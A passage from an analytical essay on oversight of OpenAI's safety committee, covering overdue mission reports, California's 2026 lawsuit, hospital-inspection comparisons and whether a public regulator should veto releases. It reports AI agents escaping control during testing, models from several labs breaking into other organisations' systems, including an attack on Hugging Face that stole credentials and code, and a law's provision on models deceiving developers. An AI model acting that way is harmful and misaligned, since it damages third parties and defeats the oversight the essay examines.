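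Other people can only ask the attorneys general to act. In May 2026, a coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether the foundation's governance provides independent oversight and guards against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

The agreements also require the company to report publicly on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. The restructuring took place on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. OpenAI might argue that "annually" means once in each reporting year and that the report isn't late yet. Without it, the public still has no official account of how the committee used its first year under the agreements.

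Even a prompt report might contain little about the committee. The memorandum requires the company to demonstrate progress toward its mission, and OpenAI could fill many pages with medical research and free access to ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to state when the committee delayed a model or required safeguards, and how the company informed the committee about incidents. Unless the agreement requires these details, OpenAI can choose to omit them.

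### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on a claim that OpenAI broke the October 2025 agreements. A public nuisance interferes with rights the whole community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's experiments put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

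The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls on its tests, broke its internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

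SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report many of these incidents. The law's duty to report a loss of control applies when someone dies or is injured. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that steals credentials and private code can easily fall outside both requirements. That may be one reason the state turned to older and broader laws.

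OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges. But other companies' failures don't refute the charge that OpenAI missed its own warnings and misled its customers.

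The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the foundation and one by the company, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading promise to a million customers as one violation per customer by each defendant, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order.

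That order could matter most to the committee. A judge or a settlement could require OpenAI to notify directors of every loss of control, or to give the committee its own staff. The state can also seek the committee's papers, since the committee is part of the foundation, which is a defendant. The case could take years, but it may reveal what the directors knew in May and June, which OpenAI has not published.

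In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### How regulators check hospital boards

Outsiders, as well as a hospital's directors, judge whether its care is safe. In England, a hospital must register with the Care Quality Commission, which can attach conditions to the registration or cancel it. The commission's inspectors judge whether a hospital is safe and whether it is "well-led", which includes how the board works. The health service also publishes each hospital trust's number of deaths beside the number expected, calculated in the same way for every trust, so a journalist can check a chair's claim that care is excellent.

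In the United States, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions. Those conditions make the hospital's governing body responsible for quality. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and few hospitals could survive for long without Medicare payments, which can end in as little as 23 days if inspectors find patients in immediate danger.

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows why inspectors' right to enter matters. In December 2017, a patient died after a nurse gave her a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. The hospital did not report the drug error to regulators. An anonymous tip brought inspectors in autumn 2018, and Medicare threatened to stop paying the hospital until it submitted an acceptable plan to prevent another such death, so its directors and managers could no longer treat the death as a private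 matter.

Inspection can still fail, often for the same reasons that boards do. The Care Quality Commission inspected the Countess of Chester Hospital in February 2016, while babies were dying unexpectedly there, and rated it good overall. A government-commissioned review in 2024 found serious failings at the commission, including long gaps between inspections. Hospitals also behave differently when inspectors are present. Barnett, Olenski and Jena found in 2017 that among patients admitted to American hospitals during unannounced inspections, about one fewer per 1,000 died within 30 days.

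Hospital boards face much more outside scrutiny than AI safety committees do. OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and could end the program, whereas English hospitals cannot choose their inspectors or refuse them entry. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to good hospital boards may depend on these inspections and on published death rates, because directors who know that outsiders will check the figures have more reason to check them first. An AI developer that set up a similar committee without outside inspection might therefore benefit less from it.

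### Should a public regulator have the last word?

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson argued that a government should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A company earns money from having the best model on the market, and holding back gives its rivals an advantage. The people who bear the risk have no vote on its board. A developer may therefore be the wrong body to decide on releases, even if it has made the right decision several times.

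Lévesque is more pessimistic about the companies, arguing that leading AI developers, despite their different legal structures, "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" when profit and mission conflict. The words "all" and "ultimately" are hard to reconcile with the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hurt OpenAI commercially. Her wider point still holds, because one cancellation doesn't show what a company will do when it is short of money or losing to a competitor.

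OpenAI wants more outside rules. Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The company has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Supporting stronger standards does not mean that OpenAI would accept a regulator with the power to block a launch.

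Governments can build the expertise that outside enforcement requires if they choose to, although this is difficult because they pay less than AI developers and have less access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and Christiano did the same for the US government.

A public regulator with the veto that Jackson wants for AI can still be as poorly informed as a part-time director if it depends on the company for its evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX before it could carry passengers, and it approved the aircraft after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived officials about the flight control system involved in both crashes.

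Speed is another objection. American regulators aim to finish formal reviews of most new drugs in about ten months, and a developer might release several generations of models in that time. If each AI review took 30 days, and five developers each made 23 significant releases a year (the annual rate implied by OpenAI's pace in autumn 2026), the regulator would have nine or ten reviews under way at any time. With ten specialists on each, it would need about 95 people. That is small for a government agency, but the regulator would be recruiting from the same few experts as the developers.

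An internal committee can also act sooner. It can ask for another test while a model is still in training, when regulators may not know the model exists, and it can order a small change without a public hearing or an appeal. A regulator with power only over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Governments may also misuse a veto, for example to protect a favored company or get early access for their own security agencies.

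These are good reasons to keep the committee, but not to give it the final decision. A regulator could review a release after the committee approves it, reading the committee's reasons along with the test results. American merger law offers a model for doing this quickly. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court, so an overworked agency doesn't hold up every deal.

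A 30-day period for Astra starting on 1 September, when OpenAI announced its final safety conclusions, would have ended on 1 October. The UK institute published its findings about Astra's attacks in simulations on 28 September. If the institute could have run the same tests on an unreleased copy, a regulator would have had the results three days before it had to decide.
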